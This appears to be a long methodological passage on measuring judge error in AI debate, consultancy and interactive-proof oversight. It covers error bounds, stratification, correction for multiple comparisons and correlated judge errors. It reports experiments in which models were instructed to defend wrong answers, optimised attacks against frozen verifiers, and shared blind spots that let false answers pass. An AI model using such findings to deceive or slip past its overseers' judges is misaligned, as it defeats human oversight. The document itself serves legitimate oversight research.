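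One of their printed examples shows why that test would be useful. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that 42 books went out on the first day and 126 on the second, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and gives 126. The solutions differ only in the last line, so a verifier has to do the addition itself.

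### When the checker can make mistakes

In a classical interactive proof, the verifier carries out every check perfectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops this assumption. A person questions an AI system about a fixed claim, checks the details it supplies, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. Suppose that a false claim passes a properly performed check with probability at most *q*, and that the person performs the check properly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case, a botched check always passes. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most 1 - *c*(1 - *q*). A true claim is safe if the AI gives an adequate answer, with probability at least *a*, and the person checks it properly. If the bounds are the same for each of *n* checks,

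$$\text{FAR} \le \big(1 - c(1-q)\big)^n \qquad\qquad \text{FRR} \le 1 - (ac)^n$$

More checks lower the bound on false acceptance and raise the bound on false rejection.

Suppose the AI claims that two large matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*. The person draws a random column *t* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so *q* is 1/2. If *a* is 99% and *c* is about 99%, five such checks keep false acceptance below 3.3% and false rejection below 8.9%. A sixth check would push the bound on false rejection above 10%. Doing the whole multiplication once, with an assumed 93.8% chance of getting it right, bounds both rates at 6.2%. The values of *a* and *c* are assumptions, since the study had no human participants.

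The same arithmetic can also show that random checks work poorly. Suppose a conference organiser checks one of a schedule's 100 requirements at random each time and makes a mistake in 10% of checks. Lowering the bound on false acceptance to 5% takes 332 passed checks, and the lower bound on the probability that a correct schedule passes them all is practically zero. It would be better to go through the full list once.

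The researchers also report observed rates from simulations without the formal checks, in which one language model questions another. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Here "accepted" means the verifier accepted the prover's first answer and the prover never changed it.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | *J* |
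|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 0.20 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | -0.07 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 0.37 |

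On the harder questions, Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Its verdicts on those questions would not be a useful training signal.

The researchers then told Sonnet 4.6 the correct GPQA answers and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). Both rates are below the 15% for Sonnet's sincere wrong answers. Sonnet made only 47 sincere mistakes, so the difference could be chance, but Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern with consultants who chose their own wrong answers. Instructing a model to lie is evidently a poor way to approximate the worst-case prover. The study reports both error rates and compares two question sets, but not agreement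 among judges or calibration.

### From average-case tests to a worst-case claim

A false acceptance rate measured on a sample can't by itself support a claim about every prover. Testing more proofs from the same prover reduces uncertainty only about that prover.

Searching harder for the worst prover helps. Anil and colleagues did this when they optimised messages against a frozen verifier, as did Kirchner and colleagues when they counted the training steps an attacker needed. The result describes how much training an attack takes, for instance that no attacker of a certain kind succeeded within 8,000 steps. A developer can use this result if it trains its own provers in a similar way for fewer steps. A better search method might still succeed, and a judge that does well against one set of debaters may fail once they have trained against it.

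A better reply is to get the randomness from the checker instead of from a sample of provers. In the matrix example, the probability of one half comes from the person's random column, which the AI can't predict when it commits to *C*. The bound therefore doesn't have to be estimated from data. It holds for every prover and for each false claim separately, so there is no question on which lying always works.

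The difficulty then lies with the person, because the bound *c* has to hold even when the AI words accurate answers to make the check harder. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* acknowledges that a success rate averaged over participants or tasks is no evidence that the bound holds in such cases, so estimating *c* is still a worst-case problem. It is a smaller one, though, because a prover has much less room to mislead someone comparing two entries in a timetable than someone reading an essay. If the list of possible messages is short enough, as in the erasure task, an experimenter can test them all.

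This reply works only where a claim breaks down into checks with a known chance of exposing an error, as claims about matrix products and timetables do. Nobody has such checks for a research plan or a piece of medical advice, so the measured false acceptance rate for those remains a lower bound that depends on how hard somebody tried to fool the judge.

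## Breaking results down by question type and by judge

An error rate is an average over questions and judges. If a judge makes one mistake on some questions and the opposite mistake on others, the two can cancel and make the judge look unbiased.

Suppose a judge reads 400 claims. Half are ordinary and half are surprising, and half of each kind are true. The judge tends to accept whatever sounds normal:

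| Claims | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | *J* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 | -0.38 |
| Surprising | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.60 | +0.38 |
| All | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.60 | 0 |

When both kinds of claim are pooled, both error rates are 20% and the criterion is zero, as for judge 1, who errs at random. *J* is the same for both kinds of claim, so it doesn't show the bias either. The pooled rates also depend on the mix of claims. If only one claim in five were surprising, the same judge would reject 14% of true claims and accept 26% of false ones, and would look gullible.

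This judge still rewards honesty. When the truth is surprising and the lie is ordinary, it accepts the truth 70% of the time and the lie 30% of the time. A judge with a stronger bias might accept 95% of ordinary truths, 60% of ordinary falsehoods, 40% of surprising truths and 5% of surprising falsehoods. Its *J* is 0.35 for ordinary claims, for surprising claims and for both together, which looks safe under the equation of Rad and colleagues. Yet when the truth is surprising and the lie is ordinary, this judge accepts the lie 60% of the time and the truth only 40% of the time. A system trained on these verdicts would learn to lie on those questions. To catch this, an experimenter has to compare the judge's verdicts on the two answers to each question, not just sort individual claims into kinds.

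### Choosing the groups

An experimenter who searches the results for groups of questions on which the judge did badly will find some by chance alone. It is better to choose the groups, or strata, and write them down before seeing any verdicts.

There should be few strata. If one comparison of error rates needs 500 cases, five strata need 2,500, and comparing two kinds of judge within each stratum takes 5,000. A stratum is worth the extra cases if there is a reason to expect errors in it, preferably a reason that would help one side more than the other.

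| Stratum | Why the judge might err there |
|---|---|
| Evidence can be quoted | Errors should be rare, since the judge can check a quotation. This is a useful comparison group. |
| Answer is implicit in the evidence | No single passage settles the question, and a liar can quote true but irrelevant ones. |
| Long calculation | The judge may lose track and accept whatever result it last read. |
| Ambiguous wording | The false side can choose a reading on which its answer is right. |
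| Truth contradicts common belief | The judge starts out on the liar's side. |

The person who sorts the questions into types should see only the questions and the answers. A category such as "debates in which the honest side argued badly" depends on how the debate went, and people tend to call an argument bad once they know it lost. Having two people sort the questions independently and checking how often they agreed would show how clear the categories are.

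Grouping judges requires the same care. A questionnaire can record their beliefs or expertise before the session, but splitting them by a numerical measure requires a cut-off, and an experimenter can try several until one gives the desired result. Carro and colleagues compared people who were more and less confident before a debate, and reported results for three cut-offs: the median, 50 and 70 on a 100-point scale. The less confident people gained about 4 points more at each cut-off, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

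Selecting judges can also remove one of the groups that a breakdown would compare. Khan and colleagues chose which human judges to keep by how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They didn't use the answer key, to avoid tuning the panel to the right answers. But a judge who sees through an argument that fools the others also disagrees with them, so the filter may have dropped people whose errors differed from the majority's. Reporting the excluded judges' results separately would show whether it did.

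### Chance findings and small groups

If a judge's errors don't depend on question type, a single test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With five independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 - 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%. With twenty, it is 64%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni's correction is also significant under Holm's, and often more are. If five strata give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, only the first is significant under Bonferroni's correction, but the first two are under Holm's.

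1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01. Since 0.004 is lower, the finding stands.
2. Compare the next with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Since 0.012 is lower, that finding stands too.
3. Compare the next with 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167. Since 0.02 is higher, stop and treat this and all larger p-values as not significant.

Without a correction, four of the five strata would have counted as findings. Bonferroni would have kept only one.

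Carro and colleagues used Holm's method, which greatly raised the p-value of one of their results. Among 45 people who began with a mistaken view of the topic, 13 changed from a wrong answer to the right one after reading a debate, and 2 changed from right to wrong. An exact test on those 15 changes alone gives a p-value of about 0.007, but after correction for all the other tests in the study, it was 0.163. The effect may well be real, but a study that ran so many comparisons needs stronger evidence for each.

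To establish that two groups differ, the experimenter has to test the difference between their effects, not just find a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other. This test usually takes far more data than testing either effect alone.

Small groups also produce extreme estimates. If the overall error rate is 20% and a judge gets 9 of 20 ambiguous questions wrong, the observed 45% is partly bad luck. Shrinkage pulls such an estimate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the group is small:

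$$\hat e_s = w_s e_s + (1-w_s)\,\bar e, \qquad w_s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \bar e(1-\bar e)/n_s}$$

Here *e*<sub>s</sub> is the observed error rate in a stratum with *n*<sub>s</sub> cases, ē is the overall rate and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across strata. If τ is 8 percentage points, the weight on the observed rate is 0.44 and the estimate drops from 45% to 31%. With 90 errors in 200 cases, it would drop only to 42%.

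Shrinkage gives better estimates on average, but it makes extreme strata look more normal, including the few questions on which a judge like judge 2 fails completely. Five strata are also too few to estimate τ well. It makes sense to report the raw counts alongside the shrunken rates, and to collect more cases in any stratum where the two are far apart.

### Results by question type

Kenton and colleagues compare the widest range of question types, using nine datasets. In three, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, nobody had extra information. The ninth used questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, were each tested as the judge.

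Debate beat consultancy across the board. Whether it beat a judge who simply answered the question, with no article and no arguments, depended on the family and on the judge:

| Judge | Debaters have an article the judge can't see | Nothing hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
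| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). An average over all these results would mostly reflect how many datasets of each type the researchers happened to include.

The only gain where nothing was hidden, for GPT-3.5, would not be significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. Kenton and colleagues used a 5% threshold for each comparison. Even if the tests for Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro had tiny p-values, Holm's method would compare GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 with 0.025.

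Stories, logic puzzles and science questions differ in difficulty and in what the models already know, as well as in hidden information. One pair of datasets in the study mostly avoids this problem. The study uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, once without extra information and once with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read. Because both versions have the same questions, a difference in results can't come from the questions. An experimenter could build other strata this way, for instance by rewriting ambiguous questions to remove the ambiguity and running both versions.

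More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts on the questions with a hidden article, but accuracy barely changed with the debater on the questions without one. On reading-comprehension questions, Khan and colleagues had found that the truthful side's advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues did not find such a clear trend across their tasks.

One of their comparisons resembles the cancelling example. In open debate, unlike open consultancy, a second debater opposes the answer that the first one chose. When nothing was hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both settings. But in open debate, judges caught the model's wrong answers much more often and doubted its right answers somewhat more. The model chose correctly on 84% of these questions, so a loss of 6 points on its right answers would cancel a gain of about 30 points on its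 wrong ones.

### Reading the failures

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems in which a chain of statements leads to a conclusion. They created the wrong answers by negating statements in the correct chain. In 11 of the 12 failures the judge made a logical error, and in the twelfth the honest debater argued poorly. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

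The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Six of these failures happened because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that supported its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and the last would have required outside information to settle.

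These interpretations suggest different remedies. A more careful judge, or one that has to check each line, would help more with the logic problems than with the ambiguous questions, because another judge might be persuaded by the same reading of an ambiguous question, and the errors there may be partly due to the answer key.

Kenton and colleagues read only failures, so their cases don't show where errors are concentrated. If half of all errors fall on ambiguous questions, the error rate on those questions is four times the rate on clear ones when one question in five is ambiguous, but the two rates are equal when half of the questions are ambiguous. Reading an equal number of successful debates would have given an estimate of how common ambiguity is when the judge is right. With only twelve cases, the share of failures due to ambiguity could also plausibly be anywhere between about 20%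 and 80%.

Kenton and colleagues report the split by correct answer for their consultancies and open debates, and the breakdown by question type. They measured how often judges preferred a position, but not how often a verdict stayed the same after a swap. They don't report agreement among judges or calibration. Khan and colleagues split their consultancies by correct answer and measured the calibration of their human judges. They used agreement only to choose those judges. They showed each debate to the model judges in both orders to average out position bias, but did not report swap consistency. Their main results come from a single dataset.

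### People with different beliefs

Judges may also fail on different questions because they start from different beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each person judged several claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. A judge first marked a claim true or false, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for an assigned side, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions with two copies and 448 with one.

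The paper's summary gives an improvement of 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 for sceptics. These numbers are easy to misread as gains from before the debate to after it. They are differences between final accuracy with debate and final accuracy with consultancy:

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
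| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups. Consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 5.0 points among sceptics. This difference is again lost in the pooled figure, which shows a fall of 1.4 points with consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues also report verdicts by whether the consultant was right, so we can calculate error rates for each group of judges. Mainstream judges accepted 71% of the wrong answers that a consultant defended (85 of 119), and sceptics accepted 53% (59 of 111). Mainstream judges rejected 14% of the correct answers, and sceptics rejected 18%. So the main difference is that the mainstream group was easier to mislead. People who trust official sources may also trust an adviser that cites them, but the study did not test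 this explanation.

The evidence that the groups differ is modest. The sceptics' 4.7 points are not significant (p = 0.2). In a regression that tests whether the protocol's effect depends on belief, the interaction isn't significant either (p = 0.13). That regression gives each person a different baseline, a form of shrinkage, but not each claim. Claims averaged more than seven sessions each, so a few that fooled everyone could distort the result. Rahman and colleagues also chose some control variables by seeing which improved the fit, so the debate model adjusts for where people live and the consultancy model adjusts for politics.

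The two belief groups started with almost the same accuracy, so people's general view of the pandemic barely predicted whether they were right about a specific claim. Carro and colleagues designed their statements so that general beliefs would predict specific ones. For example, someone who believes that no supersonic aircraft has ever worked is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s merely supported research into them, rather than that it restricted an existing market. Before the main debate experiment, people with a correct general belief, whom the researchers call grounded, chose the right specific statement 62% of the time, compared with 20% for those with a mistaken general belief, whom they call erroneous.

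Of the 507 people in the study, 92 took part in that experiment. Each answered a question, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Overall accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction). Nineteen people moved from a wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among grounded judges and from 20% to 44% among erroneous judges, but neither group's change is significant after correction.

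The larger gain of the erroneous judges calls for some caution, because they had more room to improve and would have risen to 50% by answering at random the second time. In consultancy, however, 32 erroneous judges who had the same opportunity to change their minds fell from 38% to 34%. Debate therefore seems to have done more than make judges doubt their first answers, although the erroneous judges still ended up below 50%.

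### Models with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into the instructions for their model judges. The judges all used the same model and differed only in whether that belief was correct or mistaken. The table gives accuracy before and after each protocol.

| Judge | Protocol | Correct belief | Mistaken belief | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 52% → 51% |
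| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% | 52% → 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 52% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 50% → 60% |

Debate changed GPT-5.2's average accuracy by one point, but it strengthened whatever belief the judge began with. Accuracy rose 13 points when that belief was correct and fell 11 points when it was mistaken. In a balanced design like this one, a judge that repeated whatever belief it received would score 50% overall however much the debate influenced it, so the average is a poor measure of that influence. An honest debater facing GPT-5.2 with the mistaken belief would win 6% of the time, and training against that judge would reward lying.

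The corresponding changes for Claude Sonnet 4 in debate are small enough to be chance. When the researchers asked about a different claim on the same topic after the debate, the changes were larger (89% to 96% and 15% to 6%), and each was significant before correction. The pattern recurred in the debate stage of all their panel experiments. Consultancy moved the two groups towards each other, as expected if the judge deferred to whoever was speaking.

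With three small open-source models, the results depended heavily on whether the true side's arguments came first or second.

| Judge | Belief | Before debate | After, true side first | After, true side second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistaken | 44.7% | 21.9% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mistaken | 25.2% | 45.8% | 19.2% |
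| Gemma-3-4B | Correct | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mistaken | 11.3% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The figures of 19.2% and 10.0% follow from the published averages over both orders. Among Llama and Gemma judges, both the correct-belief and mistaken-belief groups gained accuracy when the true side went first and lost accuracy when it went second. Averaged over the two orders, accuracy fell to 70% for Llama's correct-belief judges and rose to 32.5% for its mistaken-belief judges. Much of that movement came from a preference for the first argument rather than greater open-mindedness, since a judge that always picked the first side would end at 50% in both groups.

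Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. In an earlier study in which debaters took turns, the same research group found that judges favoured whoever spoke second, so experimenters can't assume the direction of the bias. When they compare belief groups, randomising the order is therefore not enough, and they have to check each order separately.

Carro and colleagues report accuracy by belief and by order, calibration, and some agreement figures for panels. They don't report swap consistency for individual verdicts, accuracy by topic, or a breakdown of consultancy errors by whether the consultant was right.

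### Whether a prompted belief stands in for a real one

Prompting lets the experimenter assign a belief to the judge and hold everything else constant. Real sceptics differ from other people in politics, education and much else, so a difference between belief groups may have nothing to do with the belief. With prompting, the experimenter can also collect thousands of verdicts cheaply.

Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85% of the time when it had no assigned belief, so it is role-playing when it is assigned a mistaken one. The prompt told judges to answer from their assigned perspective, to ignore their general knowledge, and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A judge that keeps its assigned answer may have found the debate unconvincing, or it may be following the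 instruction to answer from its assigned perspective.

The prompted beliefs were also more rigid than the real ones. Before the protocols began, models chose the specific statement that matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, while people chose the one that matched their own belief 67% of the time. After a debate, the accuracy gap between people with correct and mistaken beliefs narrowed from 42 points to 26, but the gap widened from 78 to 85 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 70 to 94 for GPT-5.2. It narrowed for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as it did for people, so how well a prompted judge imitates a person seems to depend on the model.

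The method used to instill a belief can also change which group of judges debate appears to harm. With the open-source models, the researchers also tried persona capping, which adjusts a model's internal activity to keep it close to a character such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying. Used alone, it produced the intended belief in only 58% of cases, compared with 76% to 79% for methods that included the prompt. Average losses after debate were similar across all the methods, but with persona capping most of the loss came from judges with correct beliefs, while without it judges with correct and incorrect beliefs both declined.

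Rahman and colleagues tested the substitution more directly by giving GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs and having it judge the same claims. These imitations were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the judge's profile, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. The imitations agreed with the human judges they imitated on 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a profile, which agreed on 67.9%.

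Rahman and colleagues compare these rates with 50%, but two judges who are usually right will agree more often than that even if their errors are independent. With independent errors, a person who is right 70.1% of the time and a model with a profile that is right 78.5% of the time would agree on 0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 61% of claims. For the model without a profile, the figure is 58%. The profile raised the agreement expected from accuracy alone but not the agreement observed, so it made GPT-4o a better judge and, if anything, a poorer imitation of these people. In consultancies, the profile did bring the model closer to them, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

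An experimenter who wants to use prompted judges to predict people's errors could first test a small group of people who actually hold the belief, and check whether debate moves both kinds of judge in the same direction. This is unnecessary if the developer plans to use the prompted model as the training judge, because the model's errors, not people's, then affect the rewards.

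## Comparing several independent judges

When a prompted model stands in for a person, or a second judge checks the first, it matters whether the two make the same mistakes. Their rate of agreement alone doesn't show this, since they may agree because both are right or because the same argument misled both. But if each judge's accuracy is known from an answer key, the rate of agreement shows how often both are wrong on the same question.

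### Errors that two judges share

Suppose two judges with accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> give verdicts on questions with two possible answers, and agree on a share *a* of them. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Adding the two accuracies therefore counts each disagreement once and each case where both are right twice. If *W* is the share of cases where both are wrong, both are right on *a* - *W*, and

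$$p_1 + p_2 = 2(a - W) + (1 - a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{1 + a - p_1 - p_2}{2}$$

If both judges have accuracy *p*, this becomes *W* = (1 + *a*)/2 - *p*. The table applies this formula to two judges who are each right 80% of the time. Error correlation is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always err on the same cases.

| Judges agree on | Both wrong on | Error correlation | Agreed verdicts that are right |
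|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 4% | 0 | 94% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.38 | 88% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.69 | 83% |
| 100% | 20% | 1 | 80% |

The judges' 90% agreement means that they share three quarters of their errors, so a verdict they agree on is hardly more reliable than one judge's verdict. The formula works only for two-option questions, because with more options two judges can both be wrong but choose different answers.

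By the formula, the accuracies and agreement rates published by Rahman and colleagues imply that GPT-4o without a profile made 47% of the errors that the human judges made, compared with 30% if its errors had been independent of theirs. With a profile of the person it was imitating, it made 29% of them, compared with 22% if the errors had been independent, so it missed more of the mistakes it was meant to reproduce than it did without one.

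Low agreement doesn't guarantee that judges catch each other's errors either. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, pairs of model judges read the same debates, one prompted with a correct general belief and the other with a mistaken one. Before the debate, they agreed only 36.0% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with 86 distinct debates. If that count is right, the better judge was wrong on 14 claims, and the other judge was also wrong on 13 of them. The second judge disagreed often because it was usually wrong, so it was little use as a check.

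### Where the shared errors lie

An experimenter should do the same calculation separately for each true answer. Suppose two judges accept or reject 1,000 proposed answers, half of them correct:

| Proposed answers | Each judge is right | Judges agree | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 82% | 1% |
| Wrong | 70% | 94% | 27% |
| All | 80% | 88% | 14% |

The judges' errors are independent on correct answers. A second judge catches nine in ten of the first judge's false rejections there, but only one in ten of its false acceptances on wrong answers.

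The split also shows how to combine the verdicts. Rewarding an answer only when both judges accept it would lower the false acceptance rate from 30% to 27% but raise the false rejection rate from 10% to 19%, so *J* would fall from 0.60 to 0.54. Rewarding an answer when either judge accepts it would raise *J* to 0.66. If the judges shared their false rejections instead, requiring both to accept would be better. The pooled 14% is the same in both cases, so it can't show which rule to use.

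In a symmetric debate, where the two answers differ only in their labels, the experimenter can do the sum for each question type instead.

### Repeating a judge and replacing it

A judge's verdict can be compared with its own second verdict on the same transcript or with a different judge's verdict, and the two comparisons reveal different errors. Suppose that each judge in a group is 80% accurate, agrees with its own earlier verdict 95% of the time, and agrees with another judge 85% of the time. The error correlation is then 0.84 for the same judge and 0.53 for different judges. About 16% of the variation in errors is random, since it doesn't repeat when the same judge tries again. Another 31% is individual bias, which the judge repeats and other judges don't share. The remaining 53% is shared between judges.

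Asking one judge several times and taking the majority reduces only the random part of the error. A panel of different judges also reduces the individual part. Neither reduces the common part, which includes shared misconceptions, questions that mislead everyone and mistakes in the answer key. Agreement among the judges can't reveal an error they all make, so finding one requires an answer key.

When a model judge runs at temperature zero, always choosing its most likely output, its verdict will be nearly identical on each run even if a trivial change of wording would reverse it. Carro and colleagues ran their proprietary judges at temperature zero. To reveal this kind of instability, the experimenter can sample at a higher temperature or reword the judge's instructions between runs.

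*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used a jury that could have separated random error from individual bias. Six judges read each of 60 debates between language models on policy motions. The jury had two copies each of QwQ-32B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek chat model. All six judges agreed in 23 debates (38.3%), one dissented in 11, two dissented in 19, and the jury split evenly in 7. Disagreement between two copies of the same model would have measured random error, and any extra disagreement between different models would have measured individual bias. The paper reports both kinds of disagreement but doesn't give a separate rate for each.

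A low rate of unanimity is partly due to the jury's size. The vote counts give an average agreement of 70% between pairs of judges. Six judges who each favoured the same side 70% of the time, whatever the debaters said, would be unanimous in only 12% of debates, so these judges were responding to something in common. That could have been a shared preference for one side rather than the quality of the arguments, since the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, a lean the researchers couldn't explain.

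These motions had no answer key, so the judges' error rates and calibration are unknown, and Prasad and Nguyen didn't base their main findings on the jury. They report agreement and how it varied by motion, but no swap test. If each debate had a right verdict, the disagreements among judges in their data mean that at least 70 of the 360 votes were wrong, so average accuracy was at most 81%. It could have been as low as 19%, if every majority and every unanimous jury was wrong.

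### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Statisticians have methods that extract more than a ceiling and a floor from agreement, at the price of an assumption. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered doctors who assess the same patients when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Applied to judges who accept or reject answers, their method works as follows:

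1. Guess which answers are correct, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate the base rate and each judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct, given who accepted it and who rejected it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each answer by its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

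The third step gives more weight to more informative verdicts. If three judges each accept 92% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.92/0.30, or about 3.1, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.08/0.70, or about 0.11. If half of all answers are correct, an answer that two judges accept and one rejects has only a 52% probability of being correct, but a simple majority vote would accept it.

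Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed when two medical tests are enough. Translated to judges, the method needs two sets of answers with different base rates. Each pair of verdicts falls into one of four cells (both accept, both reject, or one of the two ways to disagree). The four shares add up to 1, so each set supplies three independent equations, or six in all. The unknowns are also six: two base rates, two false acceptance rates and two false rejection rates. For set *s*, the equation for the first cell is

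$$P_s(\text{both accept}) = \pi_s(1-\text{FRR}_1)(1-\text{FRR}_2) + (1-\pi_s)\,\text{FAR}_1\,\text{FAR}_2$$

where π<sub>s</sub> is the share of answers in the set that are correct. The equations have a second, mirror-image solution in which correct and wrong trade places, and assuming that the judges are better than chance rules it out. With a single set, two judges give three equations for five unknowns, while three judges give seven equations for seven unknowns.

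Multiplying the two false acceptance rates is valid only if the judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. Hui and Walter's method also requires each judge to have the same error rates in both sets of answers. Both conditions are doubtful here. An experimenter could get different base rates by collecting one set from a strong model and the other from a weak one, but the strong model's few wrong answers are probably harder to catch, which would raise the judges' false acceptance rates on that set.

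### What shared blind spots do to the estimates

Suppose that both judges always accept a particular fifth of the wrong answers, because these contain a mistake that neither judge can see. On all other answers, correct or wrong, each judge errs 10% of the time, independently of the other. The true false acceptance rate is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. Solving Hui and Walter's six equations, with so many verdicts that chance plays no part, gives these estimates:

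| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| False acceptance rate | 28% | 7% |
| Correct answers in the first set | 30% | 48% |
| Correct answers in the second set | 70% | 78% |

The estimate counts the blind spots as correct answers because both judges accept them, as they do most correct answers. This makes the judges look four times better at rejecting wrong answers than they are. The solution also fits the data exactly because there are six equations and six unknowns, so the fit can't show whether the judges' errors are dependent. More judges or more sets would add more equations than unknowns, and a poor fit might then be a sign of dependent errors. The misfit could be small, though, because blind spots and correct answers get nearly the same pattern of votes.

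A few trusted labels expose the problem much faster. If an expert checked 50 of the answers that both judges accepted in the first set, about 19 would be wrong, while the estimates predict fewer than one. It is best for experts to check cases where the judges agree, since a disagreement already shows that at least one judge is wrong.

### How strongly models' errors are correlated

Shared blind spots appear to be common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The paper finds substantial correlation, which is higher between models that have the same developer or base architecture and between models that are individually accurate. More capable judges may therefore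 make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

The measure has two limits here. Some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so two good models may choose the same one without sharing a bias, as the researchers acknowledge. The measure also can't be used for accept/reject verdicts, because two judges who are both wrong always give the same verdict. The shared-error formula can be used for those verdicts instead.

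*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that also accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models assign to each option. It reaches a similar conclusion about capable models, and reports that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. The results of debate and prover–verifier games therefore depend on which model is arguing as well as which models are judging. A judge that shares a debater's misconceptions will tend to accept the debater's honest mistakes, and a second judge from the same family probably will too.

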